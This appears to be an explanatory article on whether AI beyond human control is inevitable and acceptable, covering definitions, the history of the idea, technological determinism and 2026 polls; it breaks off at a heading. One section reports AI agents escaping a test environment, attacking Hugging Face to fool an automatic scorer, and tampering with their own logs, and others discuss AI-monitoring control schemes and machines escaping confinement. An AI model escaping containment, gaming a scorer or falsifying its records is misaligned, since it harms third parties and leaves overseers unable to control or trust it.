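# Will people accept intelligent machines they cannot control, and are such machines inevitable?

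## What do control, acceptance and inevitability mean here?

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) would mean that people had built machines they could no longer direct or stop. Computer scientists, company executives and politicians disagree about whether anyone can build such machines, how soon, and whether governments or companies could prevent it. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the writer Ruxandra Teslo, who described "a feeling of inevitability and helplessness" among those who create AI. Whether that feeling is justified depends partly on what "control", "acceptance" and "inevitability" mean, and people on all sides use these words loosely.

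### Control and alignment

Control here means people's ability to understand a system, change its goals, limit what it does, overrule it and shut it down. This list follows the physicist Anthony Aguirre's five conditions of control. Control comes in degrees, because people can have some of these abilities and lack others. For example, a driver can overrule a navigation app without knowing how it picked the route.

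Much of the worry concerns AI agents, which are programs built on an AI model that work through a task in many steps, running code, searching the web or messaging one another, without a person approving each step. Frontier AI means the most capable systems that exist at a given time. Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every field, though usage varies. Mint's *Superintelligence is AI's next frontier* (2025) defines it as AI that exceeds human-level performance at all tasks, a standard that covers more tasks but requires a smaller lead over humans. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) includes self-improvement in the definition, which assumes how such a system would come about. This process, called recursive self-improvement, is AI systems building better AI systems, which then build better ones.

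Alignment is the degree to which an AI system's goals match what people intend. It is easy to confuse with control, but a system can have either without the other. A video site's recommendation program may push material that its makers dislike, yet they can switch it off the same afternoon, so it is poorly aligned but well controlled. The opposite happens in the AI 2040 scenario, an imagined future that *On Inevitability* (Borretti, 2026) describes. People solve the alignment problem and then "pass the torch" to AI systems, which run the world for human benefit. These systems are aligned, but people no longer make the decisions, and if they later changed their minds about something important, they might be unable to impose the change.

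People do not control a system, in the sense used here, if it can refuse to give way. A well-aligned system might give way when asked, but people would still depend on its continued willingness to do so.

### Approval, use and resignation

Acceptance is willingness to live with a system, whether through approval, use or resignation. People who approve of a system think it is good that it exists. People who use it may not approve of it. For example, a translator may detest machine translation but still run every draft through it because her clients will pay only for the faster turnaround. People who are resigned to a system may neither like it nor use it, but they no longer expect objecting to help.

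The difference affects how to interpret evidence. Subscriber numbers measure use, while a poll that asks whether superintelligence is coming measures expectation. Someone who answers yes may be delighted, resigned or neither. People can also move from resignation towards approval because they judge a thing more favourably when it seems certain to happen, which psychologists call rationalization.

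Like the public, people in the industry can feel resigned. Teslo reported that some of them want an outside force to stop them but feel they cannot stop on their own. If she is right, some of the heaviest users and builders of frontier AI do not fully approve of where their work is heading.

### Four claims inside "inevitable"

Inevitability is the claim that something will happen whatever people choose. When someone calls machines beyond human control inevitable, the word can cover any or all of these claims:

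- Someone will build such machines some day.
- Someone will build them soon.
- Nobody will be able to control them once they exist.
- Nobody can change any of this.

The word "inevitable" can cover several claims that need different kinds of evidence. Whether such machines will be built some day depends mostly on what physics allows. Whether they will be built soon depends on money, chips and the pace of research, and "soon" means little without a date. Whether anyone could control them is a technical question, though the answer may also depend on the date, since a later arrival would give researchers longer to work on it. Whether people could prevent them depends on what governments, companies and voters can do together. A speaker who has argued well for "some day" has not yet supported the other claims, but using one word for all of them makes it easy to assert the rest without arguing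 for them.

Borretti's essay argues against that move. He grants that people may well not remain the dominant intelligence over a very long period, since the human brain is a product of evolution, which cannot plan ahead, and the known physical limits of computation leave room for something faster and more efficient. But almost anything will happen over a very long period. Human extinction is "inevitable" too, if only because of thermodynamics. Even if machines will surpass us within a million years, it does not follow that anyone should build them today, just as the certainty of death is not a reason to die now. Borretti therefore proposes the term "n-inevitable", where n is a number of years. Evidence could at least count against the claim that superintelligence is "10-inevitable".

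He thinks the evidence does count against it. By his reckoning there are in effect two frontier AI companies, both in one city, which spend hundreds of billions of dollars to move the frontier slightly and draw on a tiny pool of researchers who keep changing employers. Only the United States and China are in the race at all. Something so concentrated, he argues, is something that governments can regulate. He then takes up three arguments on the other side:

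- **The economic prize is too large to refuse.** He replies that people would not collect the prize once they had lost control, and that rich societies have given up valuable technologies before.
- **If the West holds back, China will build it.** He replies that Chinese leaders have the same reason as anyone else to avoid ruin, so the two sides can cooperate.
- **History is heading this way.** He replies that the same trends would equally support other futures, such as mind uploading, and that these futures exclude one another.

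The logic of this argument is hard to fault, but its factual claims are weaker. His account of researchers moving between companies includes a third company, DeepMind, and having so few companies helps regulators only while frontier AI stays so expensive. He also overstates his example of an abandoned technology when he calls nuclear power "effectively illegal everywhere", since France and China each run dozens of reactors.

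An executive who says "it is coming soon anyway, so we had better build it first and build it right" assumes that the machines will arrive soon, not just some day, and that nobody can change this. Borretti's answers about the lost prize and about China both assume that the machines would be uncontrollable, and an executive who expects to keep control has no reason to agree. So the dispute over inevitability cannot be settled without addressing the dispute over control.

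### Three statements that cannot all be true

The link between the two quarrels shows up in three statements, each of which many people find plausible:

- Someone will build superintelligence.
- Nobody can control it.
- People will stay in control of the most capable machines that exist.

These three claims cannot all be true, though any two can. If someone builds superintelligence and nobody can control it, people have not stayed in control. The main camps differ in which claim they reject.

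Borretti rejects inevitability. He argues that people must prevent the construction of superintelligence because it would be uncontrollable. Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, quoted by Common Dreams, wants Congress to ban it. Mowshowitz reaches a similar position because every alternative he knows of either hands power to the machines or looks at least as doomed as not building superintelligence. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, leans the same way when he calls belief in inevitability "lazy", as TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* (2026) reports.

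A second camp thinks control is possible. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, as Mowshowitz summarises him, wants people to use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Aligned systems would stay ahead of misaligned ones and use that lead to keep them too weak to endanger the world. But Barak says people would quickly lose control on the current path. Mowshowitz objects that the scheme needs a cap on the rate of progress, and that Barak knows of no good way to set or enforce one.

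The remaining option is to give up human control. In the debate of late 2026 this is called handover, meaning that decisions about society's direction pass from people to AI systems, either by choice or gradually, without anyone deciding it. Few people defend it under that name. Unnamed sources told the news outlet Axios that such a view is common inside Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Mowshowitz traces the accusation largely to Anthropic's rival OpenAI. He counts Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the opponents of handover, and notes that the alignment researcher Jan Leike has disavowed it.

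Real positions are messier than this scheme because each statement can be qualified. "Will build" needs a date, and "control" has degrees. Someone may think people can control a system slightly more capable than themselves but not one vastly more capable. The sensible policy would then be to build up to some limit and stop. That position still rejects the first statement for every machine beyond the limit.

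### Why the question became urgent in 2026

For years this argument was about hypothetical machines. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models and datasets. Forlini (2026) describes the events in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI had given the agents problems from ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test with some tasks so hard that its builders suspected they were unsolvable. The agents turned an OpenAI file-sharing system into a message board. METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that OpenAI asked to examine the events of July 7 to 13, found that 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages there and that about 700 of them later joined the attack. By then the agents had worked out how to produce an answer to any task without solving it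 as intended. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, and they tampered with the logs of their own actions.

The attack peaked between July 11 and 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected its data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until July 20. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) quotes an OpenAI statement that the agents took "dangerous actions that no human directed". The company added that the models were running without the safeguards of its public products, and that it has since tightened isolation and monitoring.

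OpenAI fell short of the definition of control above because it failed to limit what its agents did and could not overrule conduct it did not know about. This was a serious lapse with systems well short of superintelligence. It is weaker evidence that control is impossible, since a company can correct poor monitoring.

Meanwhile AI was taking a larger part in AI research. In September Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its research and development work, according to Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). On November 5 the outside evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026) reports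 that METR put the speed-up at 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed roughly 80 percent of it to the use of AI in research, a share it called highly uncertain. Anthropic's researchers still used the models mainly as assistants. The public cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make checking harder but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster.

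On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of the prime numbers and had gone unproved since Bernhard Riemann posed it in 1859. Alpöge says that he steered the project towards a promising approach and that Claude then outpaced him. The proof was a file of some 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of an argument.

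The claim has held up so far. A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language's tools and its main mathematical library, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) on the Lean community blog. They had confirmed that the code proves the correct statement, and several independent checking programs had accepted it. By November 25, Luke Sernau of Anthropic and colleagues, again using Claude, had cut the proof to 76,000 lines. At the start of December, *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* (2026), on the Czech site Root.cz, reported that no fundamental error had been documented.

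A machine has checked the proof, but the mathematician James Maynard said that no human yet fully understands it, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Holtz's *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (2026) offers a short derivation but leaves one necessary bound unproved. The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award its million-dollar prize for a solution. Its rules require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance among mathematicians, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* (2026).

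Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about dangerous AI, called the hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) quotes him but also offers a calmer reading. Skill at the hardest mathematics may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, and the same models might still struggle to plan a wedding. But improving AI models is partly a mathematical problem, so even a narrow talent for mathematics could speed up AI research.

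## Where did the idea of unstoppable machines come from?

The belief that machines will escape human control is older than the computer. Since 1863, writers have mostly supported it by arguing either that machines will become more capable than people or that people will be unable to stop building them.

### Machines as a new species

Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, sent the letter *Darwin Among the Machines* to a Christchurch newspaper in June 1863, four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. Butler described machines as a new kingdom of life, all descended from the lever. In his view, people took the place of natural selection by choosing which machines to keep and improve. His example was the small watch, which had descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day drive clocks extinct. People were also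 making machines better at regulating themselves, and Butler expected this ability to become for machines what intellect is for us.

Humans would then be to machines what dogs and horses are to humans. Butler thought the machines would treat people kindly, because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones. He gave no date and called the outcome "simply a question of time".

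Butler ended by recommending that people destroy every machine at once. If readers replied that this was impossible, he wrote, that proved their servitude had already begun. He was at least partly joking, and the joke depends on a weak inference. A society may refuse to give up its railways because it likes them, so its refusal does not show that it has lost the power to choose.

The letter later became "The Book of the Machines", a chapter of Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon* (Osborne, *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise*). In the novel, the people of Erewhon heed the warning and destroy every machine invented in the previous 271 years.

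### Machines that outthink their makers

Alan Turing, the mathematician who laid the foundations of computer science, mentioned *Erewhon* when he discussed the subject around 1951. In a BBC talk in May 1951, "Can Digital Computers Think?", he said that a thinking machine might think better than people. He added that people might keep such machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, but would still feel humbled. He thought that the danger, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within a thousand years.

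Turing went further in "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory". He asked his audience to assume that thinking machines were possible. Such machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so they would soon outstrip human powers. At some stage, he concluded, "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He did not explain how greater intelligence would give machines control over people.

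Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), described in a 1960 article in *Science* how people could lose control of machines without a takeover. Machines act much faster than people can follow, so an operator who has every right to stop a machine may still learn too late that it needed stopping. If people use a machine they cannot interrupt in time, Wiener argued, they had better be sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want. The warning is conditional, and people can heed it by not using such machines.

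Arthur Samuel, whose checkers program Wiener had discussed, published a refutation in the same journal a few months later. Samuel argued that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's. That reasonably described programs whose every rule a person had written, but it fits modern AI agents poorly, because developers train them on data rather than writing out their behaviour line by line. OpenAI says nobody told its agents to attack Hugging Face. But Wiener's argument doesn't depend on machines having a will, because a machine could be dangerous just by pursuing a badly chosen goal too fast for anyone to intervene.

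The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War, added the argument that still dominates the debate. In a 1965 paper he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

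An explosion requires a further assumption. Suppose that a system has capability I and improves itself at the rate dI/dt = c·I^k, where c is a constant and k describes how much extra capability helps in finding the next improvement:

- If k equals 1, capability grows exponentially.
- If k is greater than 1, the percentage growth rate itself keeps rising, and the equation reaches infinity at a finite date. In reality some physical limit would stop the growth first.
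- If k is between 0 and 1, capability still grows, but the percentage growth rate falls because improvements become harder to find faster than the system gets better at finding them.

Neither Good's definition nor METR's estimate that Anthropic nearly doubled its speed of development in a year determines k. METR's estimate makes only one comparison between two years, so it cannot show whether such gains will grow or shrink.

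Good began his paper by saying that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He later changed his mind. In *Our Final Invention* (2013), James Barrat reports a 1998 note in which Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction". Good had come to think that international competition would prevent people from stopping the machines' takeover.

### Why nobody would stop

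Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, had made the point about competition publicly in 1993, in "The Coming Technological Singularity", a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He called its arrival the singularity because he thought nobody could foresee events beyond it.

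Vinge accepted that superhuman machines might be impossible. If they were possible, he thought they would be built even if every government feared them. Each advance in automation brings such an economic or military advantage that a country that bans it only ensures that someone else gets it first. He also did not expect confinement to work. A machine that thought a million times faster than the people confining it would have about a year to plan for every half-minute of theirs, and could eventually give them helpful advice that would also free it.

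The thirty years Vinge predicted ended in 2023 without a machine of the kind he meant, though his outer limit of 2030 has not passed. He asserted the claim about competition in a few sentences and did not test it against any historical cases.

In April 2000 Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. Joy had read a passage quoted in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and found it largely persuasive before learning that Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", had written it. Kaczynski's bombs had killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Joy considered him criminally insane but thought the argument still needed an answer.

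Kaczynski asks what would happen if machines could do everything better than people. One possibility is that people let the machines make all the decisions. People would accept more and more machine decisions because those decisions gave better results. He does not imagine that they would hand over power deliberately or that machines would seize it. In time, running society would become too complex for people, and they would depend on the machines so heavily that switching them off would amount to suicide. The other possibility is that a small elite keeps control of the machines. The elite would no longer need anyone else's labour, and it might kill the rest of humanity, let it dwindle or keep it like domestic animals.

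Kaczynski turns Butler's joke about servitude into a serious prediction. It depends on people giving up, at every stage, the ability to do without the machines, even early on, when keeping it would still take little effort.

Joy shared much of the fear but believed something could be done. He worried most about technologies that can copy themselves, such as engineered organisms, tiny machines and robots, because a small group with the right knowledge could start something that spread by itself. He proposed "relinquishment", in which people would agree not to pursue certain kinds of knowledge, and cited the American decision to give up biological weapons as a precedent.

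### Technology as a force of its own

Kaczynski took much of his view of technology from the French sociologist Jacques Ellul. Both men's ideas belong to a longer debate about whether technology shapes society or society shapes technology. Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, traces the modern debate to Karl Marx's remark that "the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord" and the steam-mill gives you the industrial capitalist.

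Ellul used "technique" to mean any method that people choose for its efficiency, whether or not it involves machines. In *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954, he argued that technique directs itself. Once people have measured two methods and found one more efficient, they no longer really choose between them. A hospital manager who prefers a slower way of scheduling operations will soon have to justify it or give it up. Techniques also create problems that require more techniques, as when cars caused traffic jams, which led to signals, sensors and software. This process can continue without anyone planning it. Ellul allowed that it could change course if enough people recognised what was happening and resisted.

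His argument works only where people have already agreed on what to measure. The schedule that gets through the most operations may not give patients the most time with a doctor, and somebody decides which counts as efficient.

The economist Robert Heilbroner defended a more modest form of determinism in his 1967 article "Do Machines Make History?". He argued that technologies arrive in a fixed order because each needs knowledge and manufacturing skills that earlier ones supply. No society could build nuclear power stations before it had mastered electricity. As evidence, he noted that different people have invented the same thing at about the same time, that inventions far ahead of their time are rare, and that people can often predict roughly what will come next. But he applied the claim that technology drives history mostly to one period, when capitalism had set technical change loose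 and society had only rudimentary means of guiding it. If Heilbroner is right, stronger institutions would reduce technology's influence on history.

The political theorist Langdon Winner asked why technology seems to be out of control when people make every part of it. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977) he described "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their goals to suit the tools they have. For example, a school that uses software to test its students may begin to choose what it teaches based on what the software can test. In Winner's reading of *Frankenstein*, Victor Frankenstein's great failing is that he runs away from his creature and takes no responsibility for its place in the world. On this account, technology seems autonomous largely because people have stopped paying attention to it, though they could do so again.

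The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the claim about the distant future most carefully. His "technological completion conjecture", which he restated in *Superintelligence* (2014), holds that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases. Extinction or a permanent collapse of research would therefore not refute it. A ban on a single technology would not count as such an end to development, because research would continue elsewhere. The conjecture therefore implies that any such ban will eventually fail, but the ban could last five hundred years first. In Borretti's terms, the conjecture supports inevitability only for an n that nobody can specify. Bostrom argued that people should slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, because the order in which they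 arrive could determine whether humanity survives.

### The evidence from simultaneous invention

Determinists rely heavily on the fact that different people often invent the same thing at about the same time. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, apply this evidence to AI. They founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which people can delay with barriers but not stop.

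Their cases include Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France, who independently found the same method of smelting aluminium in 1886. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany both ran jet engines in the spring of 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The sociologist Robert Merton, whom they quote, thought that such multiple discoveries were the normal pattern and that discoveries made only once were the ones that needed explaining. Kelly (2010) reasoned that if simultaneous invention shows that technology converges, rerunning history should produce much the same inventions in much the same order.

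The cases do show that few inventions depend on a single genius. If Bell had fallen ill in 1876, the world would still have had telephones. But the cases are weaker evidence that inventions are inevitable. In the 1960s, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price used a simple model to show that multiple discoveries can be common even when people miss much of what they could find. In his model, 1,000 blindfolded people each reach at random for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. On average, one person reaches for about 368 of the apples, two or more people reach for about 264, and nobody reaches for the other 368. So roughly 42 percent of the apples that anyone reaches are "multiple discoveries", even though people miss more than a third of the apples on the tree.

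A determinist can answer that the missed apples stay on the tree. After five such rounds, fewer than 1 percent would remain. The model therefore fits the claim that most discoveries will be made some day, but gives little support to the claim that they will come soon. Real researchers are also not blindfolded. AI companies are all reaching for the same apple with vast budgets, which makes success far more likely, but investors and governments chose to spend that money.

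People who invent the same thing at the same time also tend to live in the same society. Bell and Gray had both been working on ways to send several telegraph messages down one wire, because telegraph companies would pay well for it, and both used the same patent system. Their race shows that either man could have replaced the other, but not what would have happened in a society that wanted something else.

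Isolated civilisations make a better test. Barnett and colleagues point out that the society Hernán Cortés found in Mexico in 1519 had developed separately from his own for over 10,000 years, yet it had irrigated farms, street grids, taxes, a nobility and a professional army. This is good evidence that farming societies tend to solve certain problems in similar ways. But the match was far from complete. Mesoamerican craftsmen put wheels on small clay figures, yet archaeologists have found no carts, probably because there were no large animals to pull them. The Aztecs also had no iron tools or guns. *No True Scotland*, an essay on surprising technological differences between premodern societies, concludes that history has more workable paths than people tend to assume, but concedes that critics may doubt how far such cases apply to the modern era.

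Like Heilbroner, Barnett and colleagues also rely on the order of inventions. They say nobody could invent the telescope before people knew how to grind lenses. That is true, but Europeans were wearing spectacles by about 1300, and the first clear record of a telescope dates from 1608. The need for better lenses explains part of the delay. Two Dutchmen then applied for patents within weeks of each other. So more than one person can invent something at about the same time, even centuries after its main ingredient appeared, and knowing what an invention requires does not tell us when it will come.

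For AI itself, they add the economic argument that companies will prefer machines that replace workers to tools that help them. A person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. This plausibly explains why full automation would be profitable, but it does not show that people would lose control, because the owner of a thousand cleaning robots may still be able to redirect them or switch them off.

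### How much choice do societies have?

Sociologists and historians have challenged determinism by studying how particular technologies took shape. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker set out an approach called the social construction of technology in a 1984 paper, with the bicycle as their main example. In the 1870s, sporty young men admired the high-wheeled penny-farthing because it was fast and took nerve to ride, while many women and older men thought it was dangerous. Manufacturers tried many designs because these groups wanted different things. Air-filled tyres were first introduced to reduce vibration. Racing cyclists did not mind vibration, and they laughed at the tyres until they saw bicycles fitted with them win races. After that the tyres suited almost everyone. Pinch and Bijker called this settling of disagreement "closure". The modern bicycle looks like the inevitable result of progress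 only because we see it in hindsight.

Donald MacKenzie and Judy Wajcman collected similar studies in *The Social Shaping of Technology* (1985). In one of them, the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan asks why most refrigerators run on electricity. Gas refrigerators were silent and had few moving parts to break. Cowan argues that electric models won largely because General Electric and other large companies had the money to develop and sell them. MacKenzie later argued that steady technical trends can be self-fulfilling, because engineers and investors who expect a trend to continue work to keep it going.

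A determinist can reply that households would have got refrigerators whether gas or electric models won. These studies show that people could choose the form a technology took, and less often that they could have done without what it did for them. If capable AI can take many forms, some easier to control than others, then buyers, regulators and engineers can influence which one wins, as with gas and electric refrigerators. They have much less influence if the qualities that make AI valuable also make it hard to control.

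In a 2015 article, "On Technological Determinism", the political scientist Allan Dafoe argued that both sides can be right, at different scales. A close study of one invention over a few years will usually show people arguing and choosing. Over centuries and across many countries, their choices matter less, because military and economic competition limits which of them last. A state that adopts a technology which makes it stronger can conquer or outgrow a state that does not, and others copy it to survive. Japan's rulers had restricted contact with the West for two centuries when American warships arrived in 1853, and within a few decades the country was industrialising rapidly.

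Dafoe calls this "military-economic adaptationism". It explains why technology can look autonomous even though people make all the decisions. Each leader feels forced by rivals to act. This pressure should therefore be strongest where rivalry is intense and a technology quickly gives its owner a large advantage. It should weaken if rivals can reach an agreement or if the advantage is slow or uncertain.

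Barnett and colleagues accept similar limits when they discuss exceptions. They say countries could restrict nuclear power because other fuels were available, and human cloning because it would take decades to give anyone an edge. This narrows their claim from every possible technology to those that bring quick and overwhelming gains, which they think nobody can hold back. If Borretti is right about the lost prize, uncontrollable AI is not such a technology.

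The alignment researcher Kulveit, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, objects that Mechanize treats humanity's ability to act together as fixed. He admits that humanity is not very coordinated now, but thinks it is becoming more so and that a civilisation able to act deliberately could choose its path. Luke Drago, a co-founder of the start-up Workshop Labs, argues that people can speed up some technologies relative to others, as Bostrom proposed. The essay *Human agency at stake* takes a middle position, accepting that automation is inevitable but denying that this is what curtails human agency. Kulveit's reply is the most hopeful of these and the hardest to test, because it relies on a capacity for coordination that humanity has not yet developed.

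### From prediction to doctrine

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, turns the prediction into advice. This online movement began in 2022 and holds that people should develop technology, especially AI, as fast as possible. Its best-known founder wrote as "Beff Jezos" until *Forbes* identified him in 2023 as the physicist Guillaume Verdon. Drawing on thermodynamics, the founders claimed that matter tends to organise itself into forms that capture and use more energy, and that life, markets and AI are successive stages of that process. They called the combination of technology and markets "technocapital" and said that nobody could stop it. They also said they had no special loyalty to biological beings as the carriers of intelligence. The investor Marc Andreessen used much of this language in his 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", but he does not expect machines to escape control and has described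 AI as a tool with no goals of its own.

The appeal to physics is weak. The laws of thermodynamics rule some processes out, but a society can't use them to decide whether to build a particular machine. A forest fire also releases energy quickly, but that doesn't oblige anyone to start one. It is also unclear why anyone should campaign for something that will happen anyway. Barnett and colleagues answer that people can still affect the date, and they want full automation sooner because it could bring medical cures in time for people alive today. But if people can affect the date, they can also choose to delay it.

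Belief in inevitability may also have political effects, whether or not it is true. Dotson (2015) describes determinism as a "governing mentality", a habit of thought that inclines a society to leave decisions about technology unmade. He finds a similar habit in "permissionless innovation", the principle that companies should be free to try new technologies without asking first. If citizens think a technology is coming regardless, they have little reason to demand a say in it, and the companies building it continue without public input.

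### Out of whose control?

In *Beyond control*, Hipólito and Podosky (2025) make a related criticism of the popular picture of AI as an independent being that has escaped human control. They sort views of AI by whether they hold that people can control it and whether they hold that it is neutral between values. This scheme closely resembles one by the philosopher Andrew Feenberg.

| View | Can people control AI? | Is AI neutral between values? |
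|---|---|---|
| Instrumentalism | Yes | Yes |
| Determinism | No | Yes |
| Critical theory | Yes | No |
| Substantialism | No | No |

Ellul comes closest to substantialism, since he thought that technique directs itself and imposes efficiency as a value. Hipólito and Podosky defend critical theory. They argue that AI seems to be beyond control because most people have no say in it, while the organisations that do control it may not act in the public interest, so the remedy would be to change who governs AI.

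Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) found little attention to such questions in 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk. Many made bold claims with little support and described AI in human terms, and few considered the power of large technology companies or the infrastructure that AI needs. The researchers searched two academic databases in September 2024 and left out blogs, books and commentaries, where they acknowledge that much of the debate takes place.

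Hipólito and Podosky are right that "out of control" often means "in somebody else's control". A citizen who cannot influence OpenAI needs a different remedy from an OpenAI engineer who cannot stop an agent. But their account only partly fits the July 2026 attack. Company power helps explain why OpenAI could run such a test without asking anyone outside the company, but not why OpenAI was so slow to trace the attack to its own agents when it had strong reasons to stop it.

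## What do people say they would accept?

Hipólito and Podosky argue that AI seems beyond control partly because most people have no say in it. If they are right, it matters what people would say if asked. In many polls since 2025, most Americans have said fairly consistently that they want AI to develop more slowly, under stricter rules, and with a human involved in its decisions. But about half of American adults use AI chatbots, which could suggest that they do not mean what they tell pollsters.

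### Pace and regulation

Four national polls in 2026 asked whether AI was moving too fast. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults. YouGov polled for *The Economist* in early May (YouGov, 2026) and again at the end of the month (YouGov, 2026). The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research ran its poll in September, and *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) presented the results on October 8. The detailed figures for that poll come from the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

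| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, from Gottfried and colleagues | Feb 17–23 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| YouGov | May 9–11 | 71% | 27% | 2% | 0% |
| YouGov | May 29–June 1 | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% |
| AP-NORC, from the Los Angeles Times | September | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% |

The two YouGov results differ by six points, although the polls were less than three weeks apart. The answers to the early May poll add up to 100 percent, so YouGov probably didn't offer "not sure" as an option. Some people who answered "too fast" might have chosen it. Allowing for such differences in wording, about two-thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast.

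Pew recruits its panel by drawing home addresses at random, which gives nearly every adult a chance of selection. This probability sample lets statisticians estimate how far the result could be off by chance. YouGov chooses from people who have signed up to take surveys, according to the method note for its July poll (YouGov, 2026), and tries to make the group resemble the population. Since both methods give similar answers, an unrepresentative sample is unlikely to explain the result. The share who said "too fast" was almost the same before and after the July attack on Hugging Face, which fell between the Pew and AP-NORC polls.

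The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides the best evidence on regulation, because the center put the same question to mostly the same people twice. It asked whether the government had done "too little", "too much" or "about the right amount" to regulate AI. Between February 17 and March 20, 65 percent of 1,330 adults said "too little". Between June 16 and July 19, 68 percent of 1,320 adults did. Each wave has a margin of error of about 3.5 points. The 95 percent confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 7.2, so opinion may not have moved. The second wave ended a day before OpenAI found evidence that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so the results don't include any reaction to that finding.

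Opposition to building new data centers nearby did rise over the same months, from 49 to 61 percent, far more than chance would explain.

Even some people who are optimistic about AI want more regulation. In the spring wave, 43 percent of people who expected AI's effect on the country to be very positive said the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 83 percent of those who expected it to be very negative, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026).

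Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found greater demand for regulation. Of 1,397 adults telephoned at random between March 19 and 23, 74 percent said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69 percent in April 2025, and 55 percent thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44 percent.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on a survey with Bentley University, found that only 39 percent say AI does more harm than good. This is lower than the other poll's figure largely because Gallup let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52 percent did. Gallup's figure rose from 31 percent in 2025, so both pollsters found a shift against AI within a year. But it was already 40 percent in 2023, before opinion softened for two years, which makes it hard to call the latest shift a lasting trend.

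Many people who want regulation doubt that anyone will do it well. In the Pew survey, 67 percent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and about six in ten lacked confidence in companies to develop it responsibly.

Few people want to stop AI development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, conducted between September 16 and 18. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models to harm others. Yet most thought the United States needed to develop AI faster than China, and they preferred slowing development to stopping it.

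AP-NORC instead asked about priorities, and about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. The two polls are compatible, since a person can want to beat China and still care more about control. Neither pollster asked people to choose between control and beating China, the choice politicians say they face.

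### Superhuman AI

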